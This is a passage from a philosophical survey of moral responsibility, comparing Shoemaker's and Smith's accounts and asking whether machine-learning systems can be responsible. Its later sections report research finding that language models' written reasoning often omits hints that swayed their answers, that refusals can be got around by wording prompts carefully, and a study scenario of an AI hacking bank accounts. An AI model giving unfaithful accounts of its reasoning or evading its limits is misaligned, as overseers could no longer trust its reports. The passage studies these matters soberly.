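Shoemaker treats bad upbringings differently from Watson, who thought that Robert Harris's childhood might limit how far we may hold him to account. According to Abelson, Shoemaker argues that a person's history makes no difference in itself, because responsibility depends on the person's present quality of will. A brutal childhood is at most evidence of what someone is like now. On this view, we need to know whether JoJo can empathise with his prisoners, and his years with Jo the First matter only as evidence of whether he can.

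Some philosophers object to the method of testing theories on disabled people. *Disability and Moral Responsibility* (Ciurria, 2025) describes a debate in which philosophers ask whether to resent or pity disabled people, and whether to punish or treat them. Disabled people who have joined the debate reply that being caught between these options adds to their oppression. Shoemaker's theory avoids the starkest version of this choice, since it seldom exempts anyone from every type of responsibility. But it still exempts some people from accountability because of a diagnosis. Shoemaker later wrote about the moral costs of doing so in *Disordered, Disabled, Disregarded, Dismissed* (2022), which starts from Strawson's idea that accountability requires the same capacities as ordinary adult relationships. If so, telling people that they are not accountable may also shut them out of such relationships.

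### Anger at psychopaths and the dead

Talbert mainly objects to the demand for acknowledgment that Shoemaker builds into anger. Shoemaker argues that anger at a psychopath is not fitting because it has no communicative point. The psychopath may notice that his victim is angry, but he cannot appreciate what he has done to her. Talbert suspects there is another kind of anger, or another aspect of it, that does not depend on being understood. A person might feel it simply because another intelligent being has treated them with unjustifiable cruelty. Talbert thinks this response would count as moral blame.

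He supports this with cases in which the wrongdoer is not a psychopath. Nobody expects a devoted Mafioso or slave-owner to listen to their victims, but anger at them still seems appropriate. Shoemaker can reply that such people have a "dormant capacity" for empathy, which a psychopath lacks. Talbert answers that people stay angry even when they know the wrongdoer will never listen, so perhaps their anger was never an attempt to communicate. We can also be angry at the dead, who may have been capable of recognising the wrong when they committed it but cannot acknowledge it now.

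Shoemaker could say that whether anger fits depends on what its target was like at the time of the act. If a man was able to empathise with his victim when he wronged her, he slighted her, and the appraisal in her anger is still correct after he dies and she can no longer confront him. This reply explains anger at the dead, but it makes communication much less important to the theory. The psychopath is then exempt because he was never capable of regard and so could not fail to show it in the way a slight requires. Talbert's victim of cruelty could object that the psychopath slighted her by treating her as though she did not matter. Shoemaker could allow her a different, anger-like emotion, but if that emotion is also a form of blame, his three pairs of sentiments do not cover every way we hold people responsible.

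### Changes since 2015

Shoemaker has since revised parts of the theory. In *Responses to Watson, Talbert, and McKenna* (2018), he offered new thoughts about attributability and the role of the notion of a capacity. A more serious problem comes from hurt feelings, which Strawson had included among the reactive attitudes. Shoemaker's *Responsibility: The State of the Question* (2020) argues that if Strawson had concentrated on hurt feelings instead of resentment, he would not have arrived at a theory about quality of will. A man may feel hurt that his friend did not invite him to her small wedding, while accepting that she had good reasons and meant no slight. If hurt feelings like his are a way of holding people responsible, the *Precis* was wrong to say that the three qualities of will together could capture "all we mean" by responsibility.

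Shoemaker's next book on responsibility, *The Architecture of Blame and Praise* (2024), begins with a finding from psychology that people blame someone less for a bad act done while overwhelmed by emotion, but do not praise someone less for a good act done in the same state. In a blog post about the book, *David Shoemaker's "The Architecture of Blame and Praise"* (2025), he argues that blame and praise are symmetrical overall, and that philosophers have missed this because they overlooked mockery, a form of blame whose positive counterpart is the compliment. Mockery is apt only if the target has the flaw, the mockery exposes it, and the flaw is ridiculous. For example, a sprinter who trips at the start of a charity race and rolls into the long-jump pit has done something mockable, but one who comes second in an Olympic final by a thousandth of a second has not.

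This adds to the three-part theory without replacing it. Shoemaker still says that moral blame and praise tend to consist in anger and gratitude, the sentiments he had paired with accountability. His personal website describes both the three-part theory and the 2024 book, and does not mention withdrawing the three types. However, his account of mockery goes beyond them, since the sprinter who falls over has not shown bad character, poor judgment or a lack of regard for anyone.

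In 2015, by Abelson's account, Shoemaker allowed that free will might affect how severe a response someone deserves. His 2024 book argues that we can justify blame, including its sting, without appealing to desert or free will. This puts him further from Watson, who thought it unfair to burden people with blame they had no fair opportunity to avoid. If Shoemaker is right, a man who is capable of empathy can be accountable for a slight even if his upbringing gave him little chance to become more considerate.

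## Are there three types of responsibility or only one?

Angela Smith thinks there is only one type of moral responsibility, answerability. Shoemaker first argued for three types in a 2011 article, where he criticised Scanlon and others for conflating attributability with answerability and ignoring the importance of accountability. Smith replied in 2012 in an article with the same main title, *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*. The exchange came before Shoemaker's full theory of the sentiments and depended on a handful of short examples.

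### Smith's single sense

On Smith's account, a person is responsible for something if and only if it is rationally connected to her evaluative judgments, meaning her judgments about what there is reason to do, think or feel. If it is, it makes sense to ask her to justify it. She is not responsible for her height, because "Why are you so short?" can only be a request for an explanation.

Smith's test covers much more than deliberate action. Beliefs, fears and desires usually reflect what a person takes to be a reason, and so does what she notices or forgets. She can be answerable for these even if she has never thought about her reasons and nobody has the standing to ask about them. To be at fault, she must also have broken a moral norm. Smith's *Deep Responsibility* extends answerability beyond morality to aesthetic and epistemic responses, so a person might have to answer for a careless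 inference as well as a cruel remark.

On this view, attributability and accountability are not separate types of responsibility. Smith holds that people are not responsible in any sense for a trait or attitude that it makes no sense to ask them to justify, however much it reveals about them. She treats accountability as simply answerability in cases where a person has violated a moral obligation to others.

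### The man who fears spiders

To separate attributability from answerability, Shoemaker needed something that reflects morally on a person but that she cannot sensibly be asked to justify. He began with a man who fears spiders but sincerely believes that they are harmless. Smith had used the same example, and she takes the fear to involve a judgment that spiders are dangerous. We can ask the man to justify the fear, or the belief. We also criticise people for being irrational, but Shoemaker pointed out that we cannot sensibly ask the man to justify the combination, because he never judged that it would be good to have both.

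Smith replies that the man's irrationality is not a third thing, beyond his fear and his belief, for which he might or might not be responsible. She compares it with racism: once we know that a woman is responsible for her contempt for people of other races and for refusing to hire them, it makes little sense to ask whether she is also responsible for her racism. Smith admits in a footnote that the comparison is imperfect, because the contempt is objectionable in itself, whereas there may be nothing wrong with either the fear or the belief on its own. But the two conflict, so at least one of them is mistaken, and the man has to answer for it.

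This reply works if the fear does contain a judgment. Shoemaker assumed the man had a phobia, while Smith meant an ordinary case of irrationality, and she does not hold people responsible for genuine phobias. That exception is awkward for her because a fear that persists despite a man's sincere belief that spiders are harmless looks much like one that does not respond to his judgments. Smith needs a way to tell the two kinds of fear apart, and the example does not provide one.

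### The mother of a murderer

Shoemaker's other example was a mother who judges her son, a serial killer, to be a worthless human being and still loves him. Shoemaker thought such love shows who she is but does not rest on reasons, so asking her to justify it would be pointless.

Smith doubts that the mother's love is this independent of reasons. A woman who gave the boy up for adoption at birth and never saw him again would probably not feel it, and a mother to whom he had never shown any kindness might not either. People usually have something to say when asked about their deepest attachments. The mother may treat the years they spent together as a reason to love him, even if she thinks he no longer deserves it on balance.

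Shoemaker had considered this possibility, and thought the shared history probably explains the mother's love without being her reason for it. He and Smith can therefore agree about everything she feels and what would have changed it. They disagree only about whether she treats the history as a justification, and Smith concedes that examples cannot settle this. Psychology has not settled it either. Jonathan Haidt's research suggests that people often react first and think of justifications afterwards, which seems to favour Shoemaker. Smith answers that a quick reaction may itself contain an unconscious judgment. This protects her account from Haidt's findings but makes it hard to say what evidence would count against it.

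Hubbs (2013), in *Answerability without Answers*, tries to break the deadlock by arguing that a person can be answerable without having an answer. In an example he borrows from G. E. M. Anscombe, a petty thief is asked why he stole something and says, "I just felt like it." He doesn't justify the theft, but he accepts that the question applies to him. A woman who took the same thing because she thought it was hers would reject the question. Hubbs argues that we ask "Why?" both to learn people's reasons and to get them to defend or disavow what they did. The thief cannot undo the theft, but he can admit that nothing justified it. The mother can make the same admission about her love, so she is answerable for it.

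A defender of Shoemaker might say that the thief would have acted differently if he had thought harder, whereas no amount of thought will stop the mother from loving her son. Hubbs replies that this objection assumes responsibility requires control, which Smith and her allies deny.

Hubbs shows that having no reasons to offer is not enough to make the question pointless, but his solution causes trouble for Smith. A man with a severe phobia can also admit that his fear is unjustified, and Hubbs is willing to call him answerable, while Smith is not. If being able to disavow an attitude makes a person answerable for it, Smith loses her reason for excusing phobias, and her next argument depends on excusing similar conditions.

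### Obsessive-compulsive disorder

Even if the mother's love is attributable to her but she isn't answerable for it, she may not be responsible for it. Shoemaker argued that attributability is enough for responsibility, because we respond to attributable traits by calling people generous, cruel or cowardly. Like Watson, he thought these judgments go deeper than grading, and he added that they affect whom we choose to have in our lives. In the 2011 article, a psychological feature could support such judgments if it helped explain a person's motives and attitudes in moral and similar matters.

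Smith objects that obsessive-compulsive disorder fits this description. A woman who constantly washes her hands and checks the locks may be unable to have normal relationships, and other people take the disorder into account when they decide how to deal with her. But most of us do not think she is responsible for the disorder or for what it makes her do. Smith says the same of Tourette syndrome and severe depression. She also says nobody would call the woman a coward for staying indoors because she fears contamination. If a man calls his friend Joe a jerk for not visiting someone in hospital, and then learns that Joe has severe obsessive-compulsive disorder, he takes the insult back. Smith concludes that such words apply only to people who are answerable for the attitudes behind their behaviour.

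The counterexample succeeds against Shoemaker's 2011 definition, which is too broad. It is weaker against his later theory, which already excludes compulsions that express nothing the person cares about. The case of Joe also does not show that words like "jerk" presuppose answerability. The man who insulted Joe may take the insult back because he has learned that selfishness was not why Joe stayed away, in which case the insult was false.

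The disorder is also a problem for Smith. A woman who washes for fear of contamination seems to judge that germs are dangerous and that washing is worthwhile, so her conduct appears to reflect her evaluative judgments. Smith calls this a serious concern and says she would try to show that the right rational connection is missing. Each side therefore has to distinguish what is the person's own from what the disorder produces.

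### Two marriages

Shoemaker illustrated the distinction between answerability and accountability with two stories about a married couple, George and Martha. In *Anniversary*, Martha drops hints every year about the present she would like, but George misses them and brings her carnations, the flowers she likes least. Eventually she stops hinting and stops looking forward to the day. In *Cheating*, she finds proof that he has had several affairs, and she swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker thought she holds George answerable in the first story, where she is only disappointed, and accountable in the second, where she resents him and wants him to suffer for what he did.

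Smith thinks George is answerable in both stories but has done something much worse in the second. Buying carnations every year shows that he gives little weight to what his wife likes, while the affairs show that he disregards the most basic demands of a marriage. Smith then alters *Anniversary* so that Martha finally loses patience and asks him resentfully why he bothers. Martha now blames him openly, but neither George nor what he did has changed, so it would be strange if her outburst gave him a different kind of responsibility.

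Shoemaker could answer that George's accountability depends on the demand he violated, not on how Martha reacts. The 2011 article allows this answer because, as Smith complains, it defines accountability partly by openness to sanctions and partly by the kind of norm a person has violated. But Smith still has the better argument, because a difference between two norms gives us no reason to think that there are two kinds of responsibility for violating them.

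Smith's success with the George stories tells us little about Shoemaker's later theory. George is an ordinary adult in both stories and has every capacity that either philosopher requires, so the stories cannot show whether someone can have some of these capacities without the others. The woman with a mild intellectual disability, who can feel another person's hurt but weighs reasons poorly, is a better test. Smith would have to say either that this woman is answerable after all or that anger at her is never fitting.

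Smith allows that Shoemaker might argue that we *should* distinguish three types even if we do not now. Shoemaker's 2020 article on the state of the field contains material for such an argument. He denies that the dispute is just about the word "responsibility", because exempting people from responsibility often deprives them of respect and emotional engagement too. That is a good reason to look for ways to include them, but it is not evidence that the three types exist. Someone who believes in a single type could also try to include them by allowing that people can be responsible to different degrees.

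### Do the emotions divide into three?

In his 2015 book, Shoemaker based the three-part division on pairs of emotions instead of on stories like George and Martha's. One critic of the book finds the division too neat and asks what Shoemaker could say to someone who sorted the emotions differently. Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who keeps to the speed limit and maintains his brakes but still hits a child. The driver will probably feel he must somehow make amends, though there was nothing wrong with his attitude toward anyone. If his feeling is a way of holding himself responsible, it does not respond to any of Shoemaker's three qualities of will.

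Shoemaker could say that the driver's feeling has nothing to do with responsibility, but he would need a reason for excluding it. Since he takes the sentiments to be universal, that reason should presumably come from psychological research. The critic points out that the book relies instead on our reactions to particular cases. The critic also asks how an emotion can fit its object if, as Shoemaker holds, emotions have no propositional content (nothing that could be true or false).

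The critic suggests that a moral argument would serve Shoemaker better. In indignation we treat the other person as an equal who is subject to the same standards, while in disdain we keep him at a distance. Someone could defend indignation as part of a good way of living together without claiming that everyone evolved to feel it. But then people with different moral outlooks may have different emotions, and the number of types of responsibility could vary with them. None of this helps Smith, since Williams's driver is a reason to recognise more than three types.

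### What "answerability" means

Smith and Shoemaker also differ over what it takes to be answerable. Shoemaker requires that a person be able to see reasons against what she did as well as for it. *Responsibility for Believing* (Hieronymi, 2008) uses the word in a weaker sense, in which a person is answerable for an act if we can rightly ask for her reasons, *if any*. Hieronymi compares this with asking how much money someone has in his pocket. "None" is an acceptable answer, but "I have no pockets" shows that the question was a mistake. Similarly, a person who acted for no reason is still answerable if she settled for herself whether to do it.

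This explains how we can be answerable for beliefs, though nobody can believe something at will. Someone who believes that it will rain has settled the question of whether it will, so others can ask them why. But Hieronymi limits answerability for outcomes to those a person intended or foresaw. Someone who should have foreseen a mess but did not may be morally responsible for it but not answerable in this sense.

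According to *Answerability without reasons*, when we treat people as answerable for what they do, we are mainly concerned with whether they met the standards for doing it, rather than with their reasons.

Derk Pereboom uses "answerability" for what remains of responsibility if nobody has the free will needed to deserve blame. According to *Accountability, Answerability and Freedom* (2016), he thinks a person is answerable if they can respond to reasons. We may then criticise a wrongdoer to improve him morally, prevent further wrongs and repair relationships. Caruso and Pereboom, in *Moral Responsibility Reconsidered*, likewise keep the forward-looking parts of our practice and reject some of the backward-looking ones. *Free Will Skepticism and Obligation Skepticism* describes the resulting kind of blame, in which we ask people to explain their reasoning, tell them that they did wrong and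 ask them to try to change.

Kiener (2023) describes answerability in nearly the opposite way. It can be fitting for a person to explain, justify or excuse her conduct because of how the conduct is connected to her moral agency, rather than because any good will come of it. Suppose a man confesses on his deathbed to a swindle whose victims are all dead. There is little left to prevent or repair, so on Pereboom's account there is little reason to question him, but on Kiener's it may still be fitting for him to explain himself.

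Antony Duff's use of "answerability" comes from criminal law, where people answer to someone in particular, such as a court. Once the prosecution proves that the defendant committed the offence, he has to answer for it, but he is not liable if he has a good defence. A driver who steers into a parked car to avoid a small boy is answerable for the damage in this sense but may be entirely blameless.

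### The quarrel over deserved harm

Rudy-Hiller, in *It's (almost) all about desert*, thinks that disputes like this one seem endless because the participants are studying different things. Some philosophers, whom he calls retributivists, hold that a theory of responsibility has to explain how wrongdoers can deserve harm or suffering. Others, whom he calls Strawsonians, ask when resentment and similar reactions are appropriate. They deny that these reactions are a form of punishment, since we can decide to punish people but cannot simply decide to resent them, and since moral equals may make demands of one another without having the authority to inflict penalties. Strawson himself would not count as a Strawsonian in this sense, because he thought that being prepared to see an offender suffer punishment belonged together with resentment.

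Retributivists tend to believe there is only one type of responsibility, or only one that matters, because they care about the type that could justify making someone suffer. Rudy-Hiller thinks Strawsonians should expect several types, because they study many different reactions and it would be surprising if all of these were appropriate under the same conditions. He proposes dividing the field into "retribution studies" and "interpersonal studies".

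This diagnosis fits the dispute between Levy and the attributionists better than the one between Shoemaker and Smith. Rudy-Hiller counts both Shoemaker and Smith as Strawsonians, so they must disagree about more than desert. The diagnosis does partly explain their dispute over George and Martha, because in 2011 Shoemaker had defined accountability partly in terms of sanctions. Smith accepts that the conditions for responsibility would be much stricter if being responsible meant being a fit target for eternal damnation, and that this might be a distinct conception of responsibility. Her claim that there is only one type therefore holds only for responses ranging from disappointment to open reproach.

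Some philosophers would not accept the division. Rudy-Hiller expects resistance from those who think that blame has to be deserved simply because it hurts, whatever the person blaming intends. *Accountability, Answerability and Freedom* argues that even the mild criticism Pereboom allows is an attempt to cause pain. People who criticise a wrongdoer want him to realise what he has done, which is painful for a psychologically normal person. They can no more call that pain a side effect than someone who cuts off a chicken's head can call its death one. If so, asking people to answer for wrongs also requires a justification for making them suffer, though the pain of remorse is much easier to justify than a prison sentence. Hieronymi (2018), in *I'll Bet You Think This Blame Is About You*, doubts that being morally responsible consists in deserving consequences of any kind.

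Anyone applying these terms must first decide which response to the person they want to justify. In the lender case, for example, a loan officer passes on the refusal. If calling her answerable means only that the applicant may ask for her reasons, it is enough that she decided for herself whether to pass it on. If it means that criticising her would improve how she treats the next applicant, we need to know whether she can respond to reasons. Anyone who wants to make her suffer because she deserves it must also show that she had whatever control over the refusal is needed to deserve that.

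## Can a machine learning system itself be responsible?

A loan applicant can appropriately ask a loan officer for reasons, but it is less clear whether she can ask the same of the model behind the refusal. The model is causally responsible for the refusal, but only in the way that a faulty gasket is responsible for a breakdown. Whether a model can be responsible in any of Shoemaker's three senses may depend on the model. The bank's model only looks up an approval rate, whereas a language model could write a page defending the same refusal.

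### The case for exempting AI

In *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes*, Tollon (2022) considers Shoemaker's three types of responsibility and concludes that AI systems are exempt from all of them. He thinks an AI system is the wrong kind of agent, so changing its circumstances would not make it responsible.

Attributability requires cares and commitments, and Tollon argues that existing AI systems care about nothing. We can admire something without attributing character to it, as we do Table Mountain. If a system seems to stand for certain values, he thinks they come from the people who designed and deployed it. That origin alone is weak grounds for exempting the system, since people also get many of their values from others and their acts are still their own. A better reason to exempt the bank's model is that it has nothing resembling a care. It has no attitude toward the district,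 though someone who learned about the branch's policy might call it prejudiced. It only reproduces a pattern that the policy left in the records.

Tollon's argument about answerability relies on the distinction between explanations and justifications. An explanation describes how a system arrived at its output, while a justification uses standards outside the system to show that the output was acceptable. In the lender case, the explanation is that the applicant's score fell below the threshold. A justification would have to show that the district's record is a good reason to refuse her, but it isn't one, because most of the refusals it contains came from the branch's policy. Tollon thinks AI systems can give only explanations, so they have no judgment for anyone to assess.

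Accountability requires regard for others. Tollon describes getting angry at his phone when an error makes him miss a special offer on running shoes. The phone frustrated his goal, but the anger involved in blame also includes an urge to confront or retaliate, which makes no sense toward a phone. He argues that existing AI systems cannot weigh people's interests, take the perspective of someone they have harmed, or appreciate that they did wrong.

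The bank's model clearly fails all three tests. Tollon limits his argument to AI as it was in 2022, and it is less secure for later systems. He says no AI is conscious yet and leaves open whether one could be.

### Being responsible and being held responsible

Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, is more willing to hold machines responsible. He contrasts the view that responsibility is a property someone has or lacks, whatever other people think, with the view that it is a practice of holding one another responsible. On the second view, people's responses largely determine who is responsible. Tigard does not fully commit to either view, but he emphasises that our practices can adapt to AI. People could use sanctions to correct a system even if it cannot feel them. He admits that this falls short of the responsibility we ascribe to one another.

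Champagne, in *The Mandatory Ontology of Robot Responsibility*, objects that being held responsible is not the same as being responsible. He imagines a tourist in China whom officials accuse of spying. When they ask where a secret briefcase is, she truthfully says she does not know, but a spy would say the same. State television broadcasts the story and over a billion people blame her, yet she is still not a spy and still does not know where the briefcase is. Champagne thinks robots likewise lack the mental states that would make them blameworthy, however many people blame them.

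In his reply, *Artificial Agents in Natural Moral Communities* (2021), Tigard cites Shoemaker's work to support the claim that contemporary theories give priority to our moral attitudes and practices. But on Shoemaker's theory, a whole society can be wrong about whom to blame. To show that a machine is accountable, Tigard would have to show both that we could extend our practices to include it and that anger at it is sometimes fitting.

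It is also unclear whether correcting a system amounts to holding it accountable. Suppose the bank discovers the branch's policy and deletes the 30 refusals that followed from it. That leaves 60 approvals out of 70, so the district's rate rises to about 0.86 and the applicant passes the threshold. The bank has corrected the model, but it would have done much the same if a clerk had mistyped the figures. People who hold one another accountable often want to change behaviour too, but they want the wrongdoer to change because she recognises what she did. The philosopher Robert Sparrow also argues that only something that can suffer can be punished.

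A defender of Tigard could point out that parents punish small children who do not yet fully understand what they did wrong. Tollon treats this as a practical aid to a child's moral development. But the child is learning why hurting people matters, while the bank's model is only getting better at scoring loans. Companies may be a closer comparison, since courts fine them even though a company feels nothing. A fine, however, works through the people who run the company, and they can understand the reason for it. Retraining the bank's model is therefore repair, which belongs with what Strawson called the objective attitude, in which we ask how to train or manage something.

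### Technological answerability

Tigard (2021), in *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem*, accepts that machines do not have reasons in the sense that people do. But people often want to know why a device did something, and he worries that they will feel cut off from the world around them if they never find out. He suggests building some systems with "technological answerability", the capacity to recognise a human demand for an answer and respond accordingly.

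The answer need not be a full technical explanation. In one of Tigard's examples, an elderly woman asks her robotic assistant why her lights are dimming, and it replies that she sleeps better when night-time conditions begin at 19:00. In another, a listener asks a music app why it recommended a record. The app might reply that he liked similar music in the past, or that the record label paid to reach listeners like him. Tigard notes that even between people, the person asking may not want an accurate explanation. Someone who asks a friend why he chews with his mouth open is hoping for an apology, not the explanation that he needs to breathe.

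Under this looser standard, an answer can be satisfying without being informative. Both of the music app's answers could be true, and the company that runs it would probably prefer to give the first. Tollon worries that companies will use pleasing answers to gloss over ethical problems in their systems. Champagne cites roboticists who found that the parts of a system that inspire the most trust are not necessarily those that contribute most to its task. To address the risk of deception, Tigard suggests regulation, research into how such answers affect users, and keeping machines' answers recognisably different from people's.

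These safeguards would not make a system answerable in Shoemaker's sense, and Tigard does not claim that they would. The bank's system could tell the applicant that her district's approval rate was too low and apologize for the inconvenience. The explanation would be true and useful, and the apology might make her feel better, but the system would feel no regret.

### Language models that give reasons

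By 2025, language models could write both technical explanations and justifications on request. Someone who asks a model why it recommended refusing a loan may get a discussion of risk and fairness, including reasons to approve the loan instead. On the surface, this meets Shoemaker's requirement that an answerable agent be able to give "instead of" reasons.

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models are not responsible because responsibility requires an agent that commits itself to what it does and regards the act as its own, whereas a language model only maps inputs to probable outputs. These models often pick each piece of text partly at random from the likelier candidates, but Keshet does not think randomness amounts to choice. Keshet seems right about this, but the rest of the argument is less conclusive. A complete account of the neurons firing in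 someone's brain would not mention commitments either, so being able to describe a model entirely in terms of probabilities does not show that it lacks commitments.

Researchers can more easily test whether a model's stated reasons match what caused its output, a property called faithfulness. A common method is to ask a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and researchers check whether the stated reasoning mentions the hint. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which suggesting a wrong answer or reordering the options could change a model's answer without a corresponding change in its stated reasoning.

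Reasoning models, which developers train to write out their working before they answer, describe their reasoning more faithfully than other models but still leave a lot out. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without this training, though the researchers tested only hints that exploit a model's tendency to agree with its user. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models mentioned relying on a hint less than 20% of the time.

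A model's written reasoning can omit something that influenced its answer, and the answer can still depend on that reasoning. Researchers test for this dependence by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes or replacing it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not need the reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* uses inserted errors and concludes that task difficulty affects how much the written reasoning matters. A single faithfulness score for a model may therefore be misleading, since the reasoning may matter on some tasks and not on others.

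Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a language model, which refuses an applicant and cites her short employment history. When the bank's team changes only the name of her district, the model approves her, so her employment history cannot have been the whole reason for the refusal. This does not by itself exempt the model from answerability, because people also invent justifications after the fact, as Haidt's research suggests, and we still expect them to answer for what they did. But it means a fluent justification is poor evidence that the model weighed the reasons in it. Even a perfectly faithful justification would show only that the text it cites affected the answer, whereas Shoemaker also requires the agent to see the reasons *as* reasons.

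### Can an optimising system respond to norms?

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that better training cannot solve the problem for language models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences as a single score, and developers adjust the first model so that its outputs score higher.

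Sarma argues that, to be governed by norms, a system must treat some limits as impermissible to cross, rather than as drawbacks to weigh against benefits, and must be able to stop when it is about to cross one. In Sarma's example, an aircraft's instruments contradict one another in a storm. A human pilot can recognise that carrying on as before is unacceptable, while the autopilot goes on calculating from meaningless readings.

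Sarma argues that a system that optimizes a single score cannot meet the first condition. If accuracy is worth 100 points, the system will sacrifice it whenever doing so gains 101 points of user satisfaction. Training a model to refuse harmful requests only adds another weight to the calculation, and Sarma thinks this is why people can get around refusals with carefully worded prompts. A separate filter can block harmful outputs, but then the limit belongs to the filter, not the model.

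This argument moves too quickly from how a model was trained to what it does afterwards. A language model in use need not calculate the score its developers used in training. It runs whatever mechanisms training produced, and these could include a limit that nothing outweighs. Natural selection also favoured a single quantity, reproductive success, and produced people who can respond to norms. Sarma replies that people use optimisation without being wholly determined by it. But a particular model's training method does not settle whether the same is true of that model.

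Sarma's conditions also exclude too many people. A strict utilitarian treats every value as tradeable and would break any promise for a large enough benefit, but we can still ask her to justify what she does. Sarma says that a system that gives way under enough pressure never had a categorical limit, only a strong preference. By that standard, few people have categorical limits. Sarma has better evidence for a weaker claim, that current models do not follow norms reliably. For example, they often agree with users' false statements and assert things without evidence. These are good reasons to check their outputs, but they do not show that an optimising system could never respond to norms.

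### Personhood without a mind

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue that we can make some AI systems answer for harm without settling whether they have minds. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a community confers to solve practical problems. The community can confer some of these without the others, for example by making a system open to sanctions without giving it a vote.

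Leibo and colleagues take their main precedent from maritime law. A shipowner may live abroad or hide behind shell companies, so courts can arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay a claim. They compare this with an AI agent that earns enough money to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If the agent harms someone, there may be nobody to sue. A court could instead seize the agent's money or revoke a registration it needs to trade.

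A simpler rule would require every system to have an owner or guardian. Leibo and colleagues expect this to fail when owners die, hide or argue that they could not foresee what the system would do. They therefore borrow an idea from Roman law, in which a slave owner could set aside a fund for a slave's business dealings and limit his own liability to that amount. AI agents might similarly need capital or insurance before trading. A sanctioned agent could also copy itself and return under a new name, so registrars would have to track which agents descended from which.

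Such a scheme could compensate victims who would otherwise get nothing. It might also deter some harms, if agents change their behaviour to avoid losing money, and engineers could test that without deciding whether an agent is conscious. But it would give the agent only a form of liability, which is different from moral responsibility. Leibo and colleagues would dispute this distinction because they think communities confer every kind of personhood, moral as well as legal. The ship example suggests that the distinction holds, since a court can sell the ship to pay the victims without anyone thinking that the ship showed them too little regard.

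In the lender case, the applicant knows which bank refused her, and the bank can afford to pay. Making the model a legal person would let the bank shift blame to the model.

### Whom people blame

Many people blame machines, whether or not blame is fitting. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, asked Americans about bail decisions involving real defendants from Florida, using risk scores from a program called COMPAS. In one study, either an AI program or a human judge advised the judge who made the decision. In the other, the program or a human judge decided alone. The studies had 200 and 194 participants, not counting people who failed attention checks. Each participant read eight cases, four involving the program and four a human, and rated statements from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree).

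The statements covered eight notions of responsibility, counting blame and praise as one. Some participants saw versions about protecting the defendant's rights, and others saw versions about preventing further crimes. The table shows how much higher participants rated humans than the program. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Notion | What the statement said about the program or human | Gap for advisers | Gap for decision-makers |
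|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Has the task of protecting rights or preventing crimes | 0.33* | 0.28* |
| Authority | Has the authority to do so | 0.75* | 0.89* |
| Power | Has the skills to do so | 0.65* | 0.80* |
| Obligation | Should ensure that it happens | 0.28* | 0.21* |
| Answerability | Should justify the advice or decision | 0.17* | −0.02 |
| Cause | Led to the outcome | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Blame | Deserves blame for a bad outcome | 0.11 | 0.03 |
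| Praise | Deserves praise for a good outcome | 0.13 | 0.46* |
| Liability | Should compensate those harmed | 0.12 | −0.05 |

Participants blamed programs and humans to a similar degree, but blame and liability received the lowest ratings of all the notions. The similarity therefore reflects reluctance to blame either more than eagerness to blame machines. Answerability received the highest ratings, but a participant could agree that a program should justify its decisions without believing that it can, and conclude that courts ought not to use it. The researchers left out notions based on virtue, which are the closest to attributability, because they thought these were hard to adapt to AI.

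The results differ when an AI does something plainly wrong. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) described an AI system that hacked into bank accounts and asked people to rate, from 0 to 100, how much blame the system and its user deserved. About 50 people judged each version. When the user had told the AI to hack the accounts, blame averaged 86.7 for the user and 47.4 for the AI. When the user had asked only for money and the AI chose the method, blame averaged 73.7 for the AI and 49.7 for the user. Letting the AI choose the goal as well made almost no difference. In a further study with the roles swapped, participants judged the human to be more of a cause than the AI had been, even for the same action.

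These ratings do not show that blaming an AI is fitting. Tollon thinks it would be natural for a bystander to feel angry when a self-driving car injures someone, even though the car is not a proper target for anger. The ratings also do not show that participants resented the AI. A person who gives it 73.7 out of 100 may only mean that it malfunctioned badly, just as people blame fires on faulty wiring.

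Blaming a machine can still affect what happens to people. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of accidental harm involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping and a loss of data. The jurors divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, its user and the AI itself, and 36% of them assigned some to the AI. Most did not, so anyone who follows Tigard in looking to our practices will find no agreed practice. The researchers then explained that an AI cannot legally be at fault, and asked the jurors to divide the fault again. Jurors who had blamed the AI moved some of that blame to the victim or the user in between 27% and 73% of cases, depending on how the researchers calculated it. In some American states, a victim who is even slightly at fault gets no compensation, so a juror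 who starts by blaming the machine may end up denying compensation to the person it harmed.

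## Does machine learning leave harms that nobody is responsible for?

If a model cannot be responsible for the harm it causes, the obvious candidates are the people who made or used it. Those who believe in a responsibility gap argue that sometimes none of these people can be responsible either.

### The argument for a gap

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias starts from how we normally assign responsibility for machines. An operator who uses a machine as its manual describes is responsible for the results. If a flaw makes the machine behave differently from what the manual describes, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns down his house with a candle has only himself to blame, but if the candle explodes, we blame the maker. Matthias thinks this is fair because the manual tells the operator what the machine will do, which gives him control over it.

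A learning machine can change its own rules while people are using it. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift in an office tower learns from the building's traffic how to reduce waiting times. One day it leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. The lift was not faulty either, because it learns by trial and error and so has to make some errors.

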